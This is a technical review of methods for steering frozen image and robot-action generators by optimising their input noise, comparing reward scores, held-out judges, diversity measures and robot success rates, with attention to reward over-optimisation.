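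Han and colleagues note that generated images can overfit the classifier that supplies the reward, so they judged the images with a second classifier. It recognised the person in 96% of real test photographs from the largest dataset, which has 1,000 people. The table shows how often it recognised the intended person in the generated images.

| Algorithm | Accuracy by the separate classifier |
|---|---|
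| SAC | 0.793 |
| TD3 | 0.677 |
| DDPG | 0.380 |

Because each person has a separate agent, these averages don't depend on a single lucky training run. The researchers attribute SAC's better results to its robustness in noisy environments. This is probably partly because SAC's entropy bonus keeps it sampling varied latent vectors, while a DDPG or TD3 actor can settle early on a poor one. The gap between TD3 and DDPG is harder to explain, since the two methods are nearly identical in one-step tasks. It may come from TD3's less frequent actor updates or from different exploration settings.

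The second classifier did not recognize about a fifth of the SAC agents' images, even though the researchers had selected the images with the highest confidence under the first. The first classifier may have misclassified some of these with high confidence, while others may come from searches that never reached a high confidence. Reporting the first classifier's recognition rate on the same images would have distinguished the two explanations.

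Accuracy peaked after 25,000 episodes on the dataset with 50 people and after 36,000 on the one with 200, then declined with further training. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, and the pattern fits the milder form of over-optimisation. But the evidence is weak for the smallest dataset. Its published accuracies are all multiples of 1/50, which suggests one test image per person, and an accuracy of 0.42 from 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On the dataset with 1,000 people, accuracy levelled off by 40,000 episodes, with no reported decline.

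Raising α keeps the result closer to the random starting vector. As α rose, accuracy fell, but the images covered more of the real variety by one measure. Like the distance penalty of Engel and colleagues, this ties each output to its own random draw and trades some accuracy for variety.

### Selecting among random noise vectors

Modern image generators are a harder test because their starting noise has thousands of entries and the scores come from models trained to imitate human opinion. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) divides noise optimisation into gradient-based and gradient-free methods. The simplest gradient-free method draws many noise samples at random and keeps the one whose image scores highest.

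In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a frozen generator trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each image, they drew up to 256 noise vectors and kept the one whose output a classifier scored highest for the wanted class. The Inception Score, which uses a different classifier, kept improving as the number of candidates grew. FID improved at first but then got worse.

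Two further measures explain the conflict. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose, while recall, the share of real images that resemble some generated one, fell. The individual images got better, but the collection became less varied. The researchers call this verifier hacking, although the classifier was not rating bad images highly. It scored one image at a time, so the search did not reward variety.

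Every candidate was an ordinary draw from the prior, so drift away from the prior can't have caused the drop in recall. Keeping the best of 256 draws makes any noise vector at most 256 times as frequent as before, and even this mild selection reduced recall. A penalty for unusual latent vectors therefore does not guarantee variety.

Searching near one random starting noise vector worked better. This method makes small changes to the vector, keeps the best of a few neighbours and repeats. It improved the Inception Score while avoiding some of the damage to FID. With larger changes, FID again began to worsen, after about 1,000 runs of the network. Following the classifier's gradient made faster progress at first, but had no clear advantage over the neighbour search for the same amount of computation.

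### Following the gradient of a score

Gradient ascent is most practical with distilled generators, which compress the many denoising steps of a diffusion model into one or a few. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) changed the starting noise of frozen one-step generators for 50 rounds and kept the image with the highest score, which took 20 to 50 seconds per image. It used four learned scores. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its text prompt, and ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 predict which images people would prefer for that prompt.

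A comparison on 50 prompts from each of three categories shows that a score and a separate judge can give different results. The judge is a network that answers questions about the image, such as whether the bench is green. The generator is SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion.

| Starting noise | CLIPScore | Colour correct | Shape correct | Texture correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.362 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 61.8 |
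| Optimised for CLIPScore | 0.483 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 79.6 |
| Optimised for all four scores | 0.437 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 82.8 |

Optimising CLIPScore alone produced the highest CLIPScore but not the most accurate images. The judge preferred the images with the lower CLIPScore in all three categories. Part of the rise in CLIPScore therefore did little to improve the images, although the images optimised for CLIPScore alone were still much better than the unsteered ones. This is not reward hacking by GARDO's definition, at least for these three qualities.

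Optimising CLIPScore on the full benchmark lowered the pictures' average score on a separate aesthetic predictor from 5.65 to 5.48. The researchers also briefly tried the aesthetic predictor as the reward. Its ratings rose, but the pictures did not always look better. They suspect the predictor is easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt.

To keep the noise plausible, they add a term for its length, with a weight of 0.01. If r is the length and d the number of entries, the term is

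(d − 1) · log r − r²/2,

which is highest at r = √(d − 1). Near that point, a deviation of δ costs about 0.01 · δ² after weighting. SD-Turbo's noise normally has a length within about two units of 128. A deviation of five units would be extraordinary for a random draw, but it costs only 0.25 points of reward. For comparison, ImageReward rose by 0.69 points on this generator even when the researchers left it out of the optimisation. The penalty thus prevents extreme lengths but allows some drift.

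*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) also treats drift as a critical problem for gradient methods. It adds a penalty, based on the probability of the noise, meant to keep the images within the range the generator learned from its training data.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) compares several ways to apply such a penalty. One baseline has no penalty, a second gives the penalty a fixed weight, and a third rescales the penalty's gradient to match the strength of the reward's gradient. The researchers plotted held-out scores against the score they optimised. Their method, which constrains the optimisation, had the best trade-off for every pair of scores. It raised the chosen score substantially without significantly lowering the others. This is good evidence against over-optimisation, but the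 gain may be specific to the chosen score if the held-out scores only stay level.

### Whether mixing scores helps

ReNO's reward is a weighted sum of ImageReward (weight 1), HPSv2 (5), PickScore (0.05) and CLIPScore (1). Eyring and colleagues chose the weights based on each score's range, so that the scores would contribute about equally, with extra emphasis on ImageReward. But CLIPScore varies far less in practice than its nominal range of 0 to 1. When they left out each score in turn and optimised the other three on SD-Turbo, the omitted score still improved by the following amounts.

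| Omitted score | Average rise | Rise multiplied by its usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.691 | 0.69 |
| HPSv2 | 0.044 | 0.22 |
| PickScore | 1.204 | 0.06 |
| CLIPScore | 0.033 | 0.03 |

These are not the contributions in the full mixture, but they suggest that ImageReward dominates it. The benchmark results support this, as ImageReward alone raised the colour score from 0.551 to 0.772, and all four scores together raised it to 0.783. The mixture had a clearer benefit for appearance. The aesthetic rating fell slightly to 5.61 with ImageReward alone but rose to 5.70 with all four. Adding only HPSv2 to ImageReward gave most of the mixture's benefit, with a colour score of 0.771 and an aesthetic rating of 5.69.

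Ma and colleagues ranked the candidate images separately by aesthetic rating, CLIPScore and ImageReward, then picked the one with the best average rank, without weighting the three scores. They tested this on 200 varied prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a large image generator. Random search with 96 candidates per image gave the results below. The last column is an overall score out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model that was not used to select the images.

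| Basis for selection | Aesthetic rating | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic rating | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting for appearance made images match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for CLIPScore made images slightly less attractive. Selecting by average rank achieved between about half and three-quarters of the gain available on each score, and received the highest score from Gemini.

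The average rank lost its advantage on a test of whether images match their prompts in colour, shape, texture, number and arrangement. ImageReward alone beat it in every category (0.830 against 0.820 for colour, for example). Selecting by aesthetic rating lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, so including that rating probably lowered the mixture's results. Mixing scores protects against one-sided results when the goal involves all the qualities in the mixture, but an irrelevant score weakens selection for the qualities that matter.

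Average ranks need a set of candidates to compare, so an agent that produces one output at a time can't use them directly as a reward. A designer could instead store a few thousand ordinary outputs of the frozen generator and convert each raw score to its percentile among them. Every reward term would then have the same scale and an upper limit. However, once a raw score exceeded all the stored ones, raising it further would not increase the reward.

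### A trained network in place of the search

Searching for up to a minute per image is too slow for many uses. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a network f that corrects the noise in one pass, so the frozen generator receives z + f(z) instead of z. They used the same four scores as in ReNO and about 70,000 prompts. Training follows the gradient of the scores through the generator, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the result has the same role as a trained agent. Its loss is the average of

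½ ‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z))).

The first term stands in for the KL divergence from the prior, so the objective approximates the KL-penalised one, with β equal to 1.

The comparison of methods below uses GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether the requested objects appear in the right number, colour and position. SANA-Sprint is another distilled image generator.

| Method | SD-Turbo | SANA-Sprint | Seconds per image, SANA-Sprint |
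|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Trained noise network | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Best of 50 random draws | 0.60 | 0.79 | 15 |
| ReNO, 50 gradient steps | 0.63 | 0.81 | 30 |

The trained network achieves about half of ReNO's improvement in around a hundredth of the time. Choosing the best of 50 random draws comes close to ReNO without using gradients. The more intensive searches also do better on this separate measure, so there is no sign that they over-optimise the four scores within these budgets.

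Retraining the generator's own weights on the same scores lowered SANA-Sprint's result from 0.70 to 0.67, and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four denoising steps. The noise network raised the four-step result to 0.77. The fine-tuned generator's images contained obvious artefacts that received high scores.

The contrast was even clearer with an artificial reward for redness. Fine-tuning at the noise network's learning rate soon produced plain red images, so the researchers had to lower the rate to make a comparison possible. Even then, as redness increased, fine-tuning reduced image quality, measured separately with ImageReward, much more than the noise network did.

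Other studies of fine-tuning have found similar problems. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with a wide range of rewards consistently learned to produce unrealistic, artefact-heavy images that scored highly. In GARDO's example, training a model to produce legible text lowered its image quality.

Freezing the generator plausibly prevents much of this, since the noise network can only choose among images the generator already produces. But the comparison on SANA-Sprint doesn't isolate this effect. The noise network was trained with a penalty for departing from the original model, while the fine-tuned generator apparently had none, because the corresponding KL divergence is very hard to compute for a one-step generator. Training the noise network without its penalty would show how much of the protection comes from freezing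 alone.

### What happened to variety

In both papers, Eyring and colleagues used features from DINO, an image-recognition network, to measure how similar 50 images for the same prompt were to each other. A similarity of 1 would mean identical features.

| Generator | Random noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.770 | 0.712 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.835 | 0.763 |
| SANA-Sprint with trained noise network | 0.780 | 0.825 |

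ReNO made the images more varied, while the trained network made them less so. Eyring and colleagues describe the network's effect as small, but the average dissimilarity fell by about a fifth, from 0.220 to 0.175. The DINO results are easier to trust than those from LPIPS, another comparison of images that both papers report, because the first paper takes a higher LPIPS value to mean more similar images and the second takes it to mean more different ones.

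ReNO runs a separate search from each random draw and stops after 50 rounds, so different draws can end at different good images. A single trained network learns corrections that work well on average, and these corrections may push many draws in the same direction.

The simplified penalty may also contribute. If J is the matrix of derivatives of f, the exact KL divergence is the average of

½ ‖f(z)‖² + trace(J) − log |det(I + J)|.

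The last two terms measure how much the network stretches or squeezes the noise, and the training loss omits them. If the network cancels one entry of the noise, so that this entry is always zero, the exact divergence is infinite, but the simplified penalty is only ½ on average. Training can therefore favor removing all variation along one latent direction if this raises the average reward by more than ½. Eyring and colleagues prove that the omitted terms are small if f changes slowly enough with z. They start training with f equal to zero, which meets this condition, but don't enforce it afterwards.

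*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, the 2026 paper whose method corrects the noise without changing its length, reports a more thorough check. The researchers tracked image quality, scores outside the reward and the variety of images for each prompt throughout training. They found that the gains did not reduce quality or variety, and saw no evident reward hacking. Measuring throughout training is important because a single measurement at the end can miss an earlier peak, like the one in Han and colleagues' experiments.

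### How separate the judges are

A measure can be separate from the reward and still share its weaknesses. ImageReward uses features from BLIP, a network trained on images and text. The benchmark that Eyring and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used for colour, shape and texture also uses a version of BLIP to answer its questions. In both studies, ImageReward gave the best results of any single reward on this benchmark. Some of its advantage may come from errors that the two networks share. GenEval's object detector is a more independent measure, and its results confirm that ReNO makes a real difference, but they don't show the effect of ImageReward separately.

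In the leave-one-out experiments on SD-Turbo, each score improved in 80% to 95% of images when it was left out of the reward, which suggests that the gains are not specific to the scores in the reward. However, PickScore and HPSv2 are built on the same type of CLIP network as CLIPScore, so here too the omitted score was never entirely independent of the others.

Gemini's marks are further removed from the reward, but its overall mark is an average of five marks that changed by different amounts. With 64 rounds of search, FLUX.1-dev gained 7.8 points for originality, 5.4 for emotional resonance and 4.5 for accuracy to the prompt. Visual quality rose by only 0.6 points, and internal consistency did not change. Someone who mainly wants cleaner images would therefore get little from this search.

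The most relevant evidence comes from human raters. In a study with slightly more than 1,000 prompts, online workers preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it in up to 77% of comparisons. They also preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those from SDXL, a larger model that takes 50 denoising steps, in more than 60% of comparisons. The advantage was larger for appearance than for faithfulness to the prompt. Eyring and colleagues warn that online ratings like these can be noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a result of 77%.

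*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in scores while people judge the images to be worse, and lists ReNO among the methods that suffer from it. It argues that stopping early avoids the collapse but doesn't remove the cause. The favourable human ratings are compatible with this, since they apply to 50 rounds with four scores. Eyring and colleagues themselves say that finding the noise with the highest possible reward would be undesirable, because it could exploit the scoring networks. A human study comparing images after 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds would show where the improvement ends.

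## Robot trials: choosing the noise input of a frozen action generator

In robot experiments, the reward usually comes from task success, such as whether the robot put the cube in the bowl, instead of a classifier. Most of these experiments also have no discriminator to score realism. The frozen generator has learned to imitate demonstrations, and some experiments limit the noise the agent can choose. This limit serves the same purpose as a discriminator by keeping the noise close to the inputs the generator was trained on.

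A reward for real success is much harder to exploit than a network's score for an image, so the success rate can serve as both the reward and the test. But the agent still learns from a critic's predictions, which can be wrong, and limiting the noise involves no check on the movement the generator produces from it.

### Noise as the agent's action

Wagenmaker and colleagues' method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), steers a diffusion policy. This is a diffusion model that takes the robot's observations and starting noise and outputs the next few movements. DSRL treats the model as part of the environment, so the agent's action is the noise vector.

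Different noise vectors often lead to nearly the same movement. If every demonstrator grasped a cup in the same way, almost any noise will decode to roughly that grasp. An ordinary critic has to learn the value of each region of noise space from separate robot trials, even where the regions are equivalent. One version of DSRL avoids this waste with two critics:

1. The movement critic learns from stored trials to predict the future reward of a movement in a given state.
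2. The software draws random noise from the prior, decodes it with the frozen generator, and gets the movement critic's prediction for the result. The noise critic learns to reproduce this prediction from the noise alone.
3. The agent is then adjusted towards noise that the noise critic rates more highly.

The second step takes computation but no robot time. A single trial therefore provides information about every noise vector that decodes to a similar movement, including ones the agent has never tried. On Square, a simulated assembly task, the version without the movement critic needed about twice as many samples as the two-critic version. The two-critic version can also learn from old recordings, even though they don't include the noise that would have produced the recorded movements.

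The trials on physical robots used the simpler version, which applies SAC directly to the noise, so their results don't depend on the second critic.

### Results on physical arms

| Task | Frozen generator | With trained agent | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | 2/10 | 9/10 | about 40 |
| Turn on a toaster | 5/20 | 18/20 | 80 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 15/20 | 19/20 | 65 |

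For the cube task, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a small diffusion policy on 10 human demonstrations with a Franka arm. They also tried RLPD, which trains a new controller by reinforcement learning and uses the same demonstrations as examples. RLPD scored 0/10, even when a person corrected it during training. With so few demonstrations, training a generator on them and then steering it worked much better.

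The other two tasks used π0, a robot model with 3.3 billion parameters that follows written instructions. Training the agent took a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Training a small add-on to π0 needs at least 22.5 GB, and retraining the whole model needs at least 70 GB.

The gains on the cube and toaster tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. If steering had no effect, a gap as large as the cube task's would appear in less than 1% of such comparisons. The figure for the spoon task is about 18%, so that result is weak evidence on its own.

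### What the frozen generator must already contain

An agent that only chooses the noise depends on the movements the generator can produce. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested how much this matters in Can, a simulated task in which an arm moves a can. They varied the generator's size, the skill of the people who recorded its training data, and how long it was trained. The frozen generators' success rates differed considerably, but the agent learned to steer all of them. Data from the least skilled operators slowed the agent's learning at first and led to slightly slower movements at the end. Training the generator three times as long made almost no difference.

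Two generators of different sizes had nearly the same success rate before steering, but the agent improved the larger one faster. The starting success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a generator can be steered. Wagenmaker and colleagues say they have no way to predict how much steering can improve a generator.

Their experiments with recorded data support the same point more strongly. For each of ten simulated tasks, they trained a generator on recordings, froze it, and trained the agent on the same recordings without any new trials. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the tasks, next to the best of ten other methods.

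| Task | Frozen generator | With agent | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 3 | 93 | 97 |
| Two cubes | 0 | 53 | 36 |
| Scene with several objects | 0 | 88 | 76 |
| 4 × 4 puzzle | 0 | 37 | 26 |
| 3 × 3 puzzle | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Giant maze | 0 | 0 | 27 |

A generator that almost always fails at a task can still be capable of every movement the task requires. Suppose a task takes 20 correct movements in a row, and the generator produces the correct movement half the time at each step. With random noise, it will finish about once in a million attempts, but an agent that picks the right noise at every step will always succeed.

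The two zeros are harder to explain. Other methods had some success with the same recordings, so the data was of some use. The generator may have been unable to produce a necessary movement, or the agent may have failed to find the noise for it. We can't tell which from success rates alone. DSRL also had some advantages in the comparison, since it used ten critics and the other methods used two.

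### A limited shift of random noise

In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz object that DSRL replaces the prior with the agent's own distribution. Their alternative, LP-DS, still draws random noise ε but trains the agent to shift it. The generator receives ε + Δ(s, ε), where the shift Δ depends on both the state s and the noise ε.

The agent maximises the predicted reward Q on the condition that the average squared length of the shift stays at or below a chosen value δ. Training turns this condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight α, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

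E[Q(s, ε + Δ) − α(‖Δ‖² − δ)].

If the average squared shift exceeds δ, α rises and the penalty grows. If it is below δ, α falls, but never below zero. Unlike the KL-penalised objective described earlier, which fixes the penalty weight β and lets the distance from the prior vary, LP-DS fixes the distance and adjusts the weight. This helps when the scale of the reward is unknown.

LP-DS uses the approximation from Noise Hypernetworks that the KL divergence from the prior is about half the average squared shift. Most of the experiments set that average, δ, to 0.35, so the divergence is about 0.175 in each state and a typical shift has length √0.35 ≈ 0.59. If the shift were the same for every draw, someone shown one noise vector could tell whether it had been shifted only 62% of the time.

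Simsir and Oguz tested LP-DS with parts removed on Pen, a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Removing only the hard bound on the noise did little harm. Removing only the adjustable penalty lowered success and made the movements steadily less varied. With both removed, training was highly unstable and success was low. On a simulated walker, they also applied the learned shift to the finished movement instead of the noise, and performance soon levelled off far below that of the noise version.

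The agent was trained in a simulation of each task and then run on a Franka arm. Successes rose from 18/40 to 33/40 for picking up and placing a cube, and from 11/20 to 17/20 for hanging a mug on a holder. The improvement on the cube task is clear, but a gap as large as the one on the mug task would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Every agent run on the arm had the limit on the shift, so these trials support noise-space steering in general rather than the limit itself.

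### Whether any noise gives a familiar movement

The two papers disagree about how far an agent can safely move from the prior. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy produces only movements like those in its training data, whatever noise it receives, so the agent can search the noise space freely. But Simsir and Oguz report that on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DSRL's noise vectors grew very long and performance fell, while LP-DS kept its vectors shorter and avoided the decline.

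Much of the disagreement comes from different bounds on the noise. HalfCheetah has six joints and the generator plans four steps at once, so the noise has 24 entries and a typical length of √24, about 4.9. Wagenmaker and colleagues limited each entry to between −1.5 and 1.5 on this task, so the length could be at most 7.3. The test by Simsir and Oguz allowed a length of 100, about twenty times the typical value, so it shows how DSRL behaves without its usual bound.

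Wagenmaker and colleagues don't fully rely on their own claim either. In their appendix, they warn that the generator may behave unreliably on noise that would have been rare in training, and they recommend noise bounds between 1 and 3 for learning from new trials and between 0.5 and 1.5 for learning from recordings.

The noise critic, as well as the generator, may fail at such lengths. In the two-critic version of DSRL and in LP-DS, this critic trains only on draws from the prior, nearly all of which are shorter than 8 on HalfCheetah. At a length of 50, its predictions are extrapolations, and an agent that maximises them will move towards vectors for which they are too high. Off-prior drift could therefore be partly a form of over-optimisation caused by the critic's errors. Simsir and Oguz show only that long vectors and poor performance occurred together.

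Evidence also suggests that moderate departures from standard normal noise can be harmless. In simulation, π0 plans 50 steps with 32 numbers each, so its noise input has 1,600 entries. Wagenmaker and colleagues let the agent choose only 32 numbers and copied them 50 times. A standard normal would never produce 50 identical blocks, yet success on a simulated pick-and-place task rose from about 20% to about 100%. For some tasks with recorded data, they used a bound of 0.5, which forces every noise vector to be less than half the typical length. The agent reached 93% on one of these, the single-cube task.

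A wide range of noise can work, but not all noise does. The range depends on the model, as Liu and colleagues found when they tested two robot models. Before training an agent, a designer can check the range without any robot time by decoding noise of different lengths and comparing the movements with the demonstrations.

The ten benchmark tasks are a fairer test of LP-DS because DSRL had sensible bounds in them. LP-DS did better on most of these tasks. On the simulated walker, it scored about 5,000, against roughly 4,000 for the best competing method.

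### Loss of diversity in control tasks

To measure loss of diversity, Simsir and Oguz built a simple task with four equally good goals at the corners of a square. The frozen generator reached all four. After training, DSRL reached only one. LP-DS still reached several with δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, but only one with δ = 0.1.

A limit of 0.1 looks strict, since it corresponds to a divergence of only 0.05 per state. But the divergence adds up over an episode. Over 20 steps it comes to 1.0, and because the limit applies to an average, the agent can spend almost all of it on the few steps that decide the direction. Suppose the frozen generator reaches the four goals equally often. Sending a share p of episodes to one goal then requires a total divergence of at least

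p · log(4p) + (1 − p) · log(4(1 − p)/3).

A total of 1.0 allows p to reach 91%. With δ = 0.05 the maximum is 73%, and with δ = 0.01 it is 46%. These figures use the paper's approximation and assume fresh noise at every step, but they fit the results well. They also suggest that the usual setting of δ = 0.35 offers little protection when an agent makes many choices in a row. Over 20 steps it allows a total of 3.5, but sending every episode to one goal requires only log 4, about 1.4.

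A second test, in a simulated obstacle course with many possible routes, supports this. LP-DS kept a broad range of routes at δ = 0.01 and several at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.3 it concentrated on a narrow set but performed better. DSRL again used a single route.

Simsir and Oguz measured how varied the movements were in each state on the Pen task. LP-DS kept more variety than DSRL at δ = 0.35, and DPPO, which retrains the generator with PPO, stayed close to the original level. However, DPPO also stopped reaching some of the four goals in the simple task. Varied movements do not guarantee varied routes, because a robot may vary its grip or speed while always going the same way around an obstacle.

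### Retraining the whole generator instead

A frozen generator can only produce movements it could already make. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of this limit in *OGPO* by comparing DSRL with their own method, which retrains all of the generator's weights. (This is a different Patil from the one who searched for a single good noise vector.) OGPO trains a critic on stored robot trials, then treats the denoising steps as a separate short episode, with the critic's prediction for the finished movement as the reward. It can run thousands of these episodes without moving the robot.

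All the methods started from generators that succeeded at most half the time, and none could use the original demonstrations during further training. DSRL did poorly on kitchen tasks, where the starting generator was weak, and on tasks that need high precision. It was also sensitive to its settings, and on some tasks its performance collapsed despite heavy tuning. OGPO learned faster and reached higher success rates on most tasks, but did worse on a set of simulated hand tasks.

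Patil and colleagues attribute some of DSRL's instability to their use of flow models, because the original low-data experiments used diffusion models. The model type may not explain much, since DSRL also steered π0, a flow model, and LP-DS reached similar results with flow and diffusion generators on a simulated hopping robot. The weak starting generators and the lack of demonstrations seem at least as important.

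Retraining has its own over-optimisation problem. In its basic form, OGPO finished tasks faster and faster while its success rate stalled or fluctuated. Patil and colleagues blame errors in the critic, but the reward also encourages this behaviour because it subtracts 1 for every step until the task is done. Suppose an episode lasts at most 400 steps. A robot that always succeeds after 200 steps scores −200. A robot that succeeds after 150 steps in 90% of episodes and fails in the rest averages −175, so it gets the better reward even if the critic is perfect.

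Critic errors mattered more when the critic worked from camera images. Basic OGPO failed to improve in that case, though it learned well when only the generator used images. One remedy adds imitation of the robot's own successful trials. Another, which made training from images stable, updates the generator only when all the critics agree on whether a movement is better or worse than average. DSRL failed to learn from images in the same setting.

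OGPO also kept a wide variety of movements. On a task of threading a tool through a hole, the remaining variation was mostly in directions where the critic's prediction hardly changed, and such variation barely lowers the reward. Freezing the generator is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping variety.

### Practising inside a learned world model

Robot trials are slow, so *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) trains the steering agent inside a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each movement. An imagined trial has no real outcome, so a small classifier estimates from the world model's internal state whether the task is complete. Each step classified as complete earns a reward of 1.

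In this setting, the agent can exploit errors in both networks by finding noise that succeeds in the model but not on the robot. To discourage this, the training loss includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between the movement from the agent's average noise and the movement from random noise. Because this penalty applies to the output, it is closer to a discriminator than a bound on the noise is. However, it also pulls the agent, on average, towards the mean of the generator's usual movements. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean movement goes straight into it. The penalty's small weight, 0.05, limits this effect.

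A second flaw in the reward is that the agent could earn more by keeping the classifier's probability of success between 50% and 90% than by finishing. It earns 1 for each step at which that probability is above 50%, but an imagined trial ends once the probability passes 90%. The gains on a real robot suggest that the agents seldom exploited this flaw.

The table shows the results on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with drawers, switches and lights. Each agent practised one of eight tasks in the world model, and the researchers then tested it on all eight in the simulator.

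| Method | Success on practised task | Average change over all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen generator | 63.7% | – |
| All weights retrained | 79.2% | −43.9 points |
| DSRL in the world model | 81.8% | −5.3 points |
| DSRL with rehearsal | 79.8% | +1.6 points |

Steering performed as well as retraining on the practised task and reduced performance on the other tasks far less. During rehearsal, the world model also replays the other tasks from stored starting images, and a KL penalty keeps the agent's noise close to the noise it previously used for them. For tasks the agent has not yet learned to steer, the penalty keeps the noise close to the standard normal prior.

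A frozen generator doesn't prevent forgetting when a single agent steers every task. Tharwat and colleagues had an agent learn eight new tasks in sequence on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, with π0 as the generator. The agent finished with an average success rate of 16.9% on these tasks without rehearsal, compared with 74.9% with rehearsal. Without rehearsal, it also lost 30.8 points on tasks that π0 had already learned. Switching the agent off restores the generator's original behavior, whereas undoing retraining requires a saved copy of the old weights.

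The LIBERO agents learned in the simulator because the available world model was too inaccurate. Robot policies trained on real demonstrations of the new tasks succeeded 74.9% of the time, compared with only 19.6% for policies trained on the world model's replays of the same demonstrations. This comparison is a useful test to run before any agent practises in a world model. The replays were still good enough for rehearsal, where the agent only has to repeat its earlier choices in roughly the right situations.

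On a real Franka arm, a world model trained on six hours of recordings was accurate enough for the agent to improve by practising only inside it. Success rates on three tasks started at 50% to 55% and rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. After training on all three tasks, the agent with rehearsal averaged 30 points above the frozen generator, compared with 15 points for the agent without rehearsal. With 20 trials per task, the difference between the two agents is about 9 successes in 60, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

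### Moving through a crowd

When a robot learns among people, its mistakes during training matter as much as its final performance. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) used DSRL to teach a wheeled robot local rules, such as keeping to one side of a corridor, without making it worse at reaching its destination. The generator had learned only from successful simulated journeys. The agent could set each noise entry between −3 and 3.

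In simulation, DSRL largely kept the frozen generator's success rate throughout training, apart from a small early drop in a crowd of 15 pedestrians. DPPO and a method that adds learned corrections to the finished movement had much larger drops. Policy Decorator, which limits the size of such corrections, came closest to DSRL, but its results varied more between training runs.

This stability is more impressive because the reward's weights are poorly balanced. Reaching the destination adds 1, a collision subtracts 0.25 and ends the episode, and breaking a local rule also subtracts 0.25. If the last penalty applies at every quarter-second step, as the formula implies, five steps on the wrong side subtract more than reaching the destination adds. An immediate collision would then score higher than a long journey on the wrong side. The frozen generator probably offers some protection, since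 it has learned only from journeys without collisions and gives the agent few ways to cause one.

This protection limits how much reward the agent can gain. Nagahisa and colleagues repeated the two keep-to-one-side tasks with a physical robot and virtual pedestrians. Policy Decorator earned a higher total reward than DSRL, but its success rate fell substantially on the keep-left task and its journeys became slower on both tasks. DSRL gained less reward but stayed closer to the original success rate and journey time. The researchers suspect that the physical robot's lower top speed left the generator with fewer distinct movements for the agent to choose from. They have not yet trained the robot among real pedestrians, where it would also have to detect people and track its own position.

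## Measurements of what a frozen generator can be made to produce

A rising reward shows that an agent is finding higher-scoring outputs. It doesn't show how much higher the frozen generator's outputs could score, or whether progress stops because the generator can't produce a better output or because the agent can't find one. Several studies try to measure these two limits separately.

### Three meanings of "can produce"

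The statement that a generator can produce a handwritten 4 could mean any of the following:

- Some latent vector yields a 4, however unlikely that vector is under the prior.
- Ordinary draws from the prior sometimes yield a 4.
- A particular person or agent can find a latent vector that yields a 4.

A generator trained without any images of the digit 4 may have no latent vector that produces one. An agent whose reward comes from a classifier would then find, at best, a shape that the classifier misclassifies as a 4.

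If a generator yields a 4 from only one prior draw in 10,000, finding a 4 by random drawing is slow, and a pass-or-fail reward gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. But once an agent has found the region that produces 4s, it can return there every time. The vectors in that region may all have typical lengths, in which case a limit on length wouldn't exclude them. A KL penalty does reflect the region's rarity, because an agent that draws only from this region, with the same relative probabilities as under the prior, has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2.

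Finally, suppose one random draw in ten produces a 4, but the 4s come from thousands of tiny regions of the latent space, scattered among the regions for other digits. Random drawing soon finds a 4. An agent may do worse, because a small change in its latent vector can change the digit, and its critic has to learn a reward that changes sharply over short distances.

Large image generators have rare outputs of this kind. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), which introduced SeedSelect, found that a frozen diffusion model could draw objects it usually got wrong if the starting noise was carefully chosen. The paper attributes this to training, which pairs common objects with noise from all over the noise space but rare objects with noise from only a small part of it.

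The existence of a noise vector that produces a given output tells us little about a diffusion model, because almost any such model has one for every possible output when sampling is deterministic. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove this in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. Each sampling step adds a correction to the current noisy item x, and the network computes this correction from a normalised copy of x. Normalisation limits the size of the copy and therefore of the correction. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that, for any target, the step maps some x exactly to it. The proof does not establish how probable the required noise is, and Jiang and Haghtalab stress that finding it may be infeasible.

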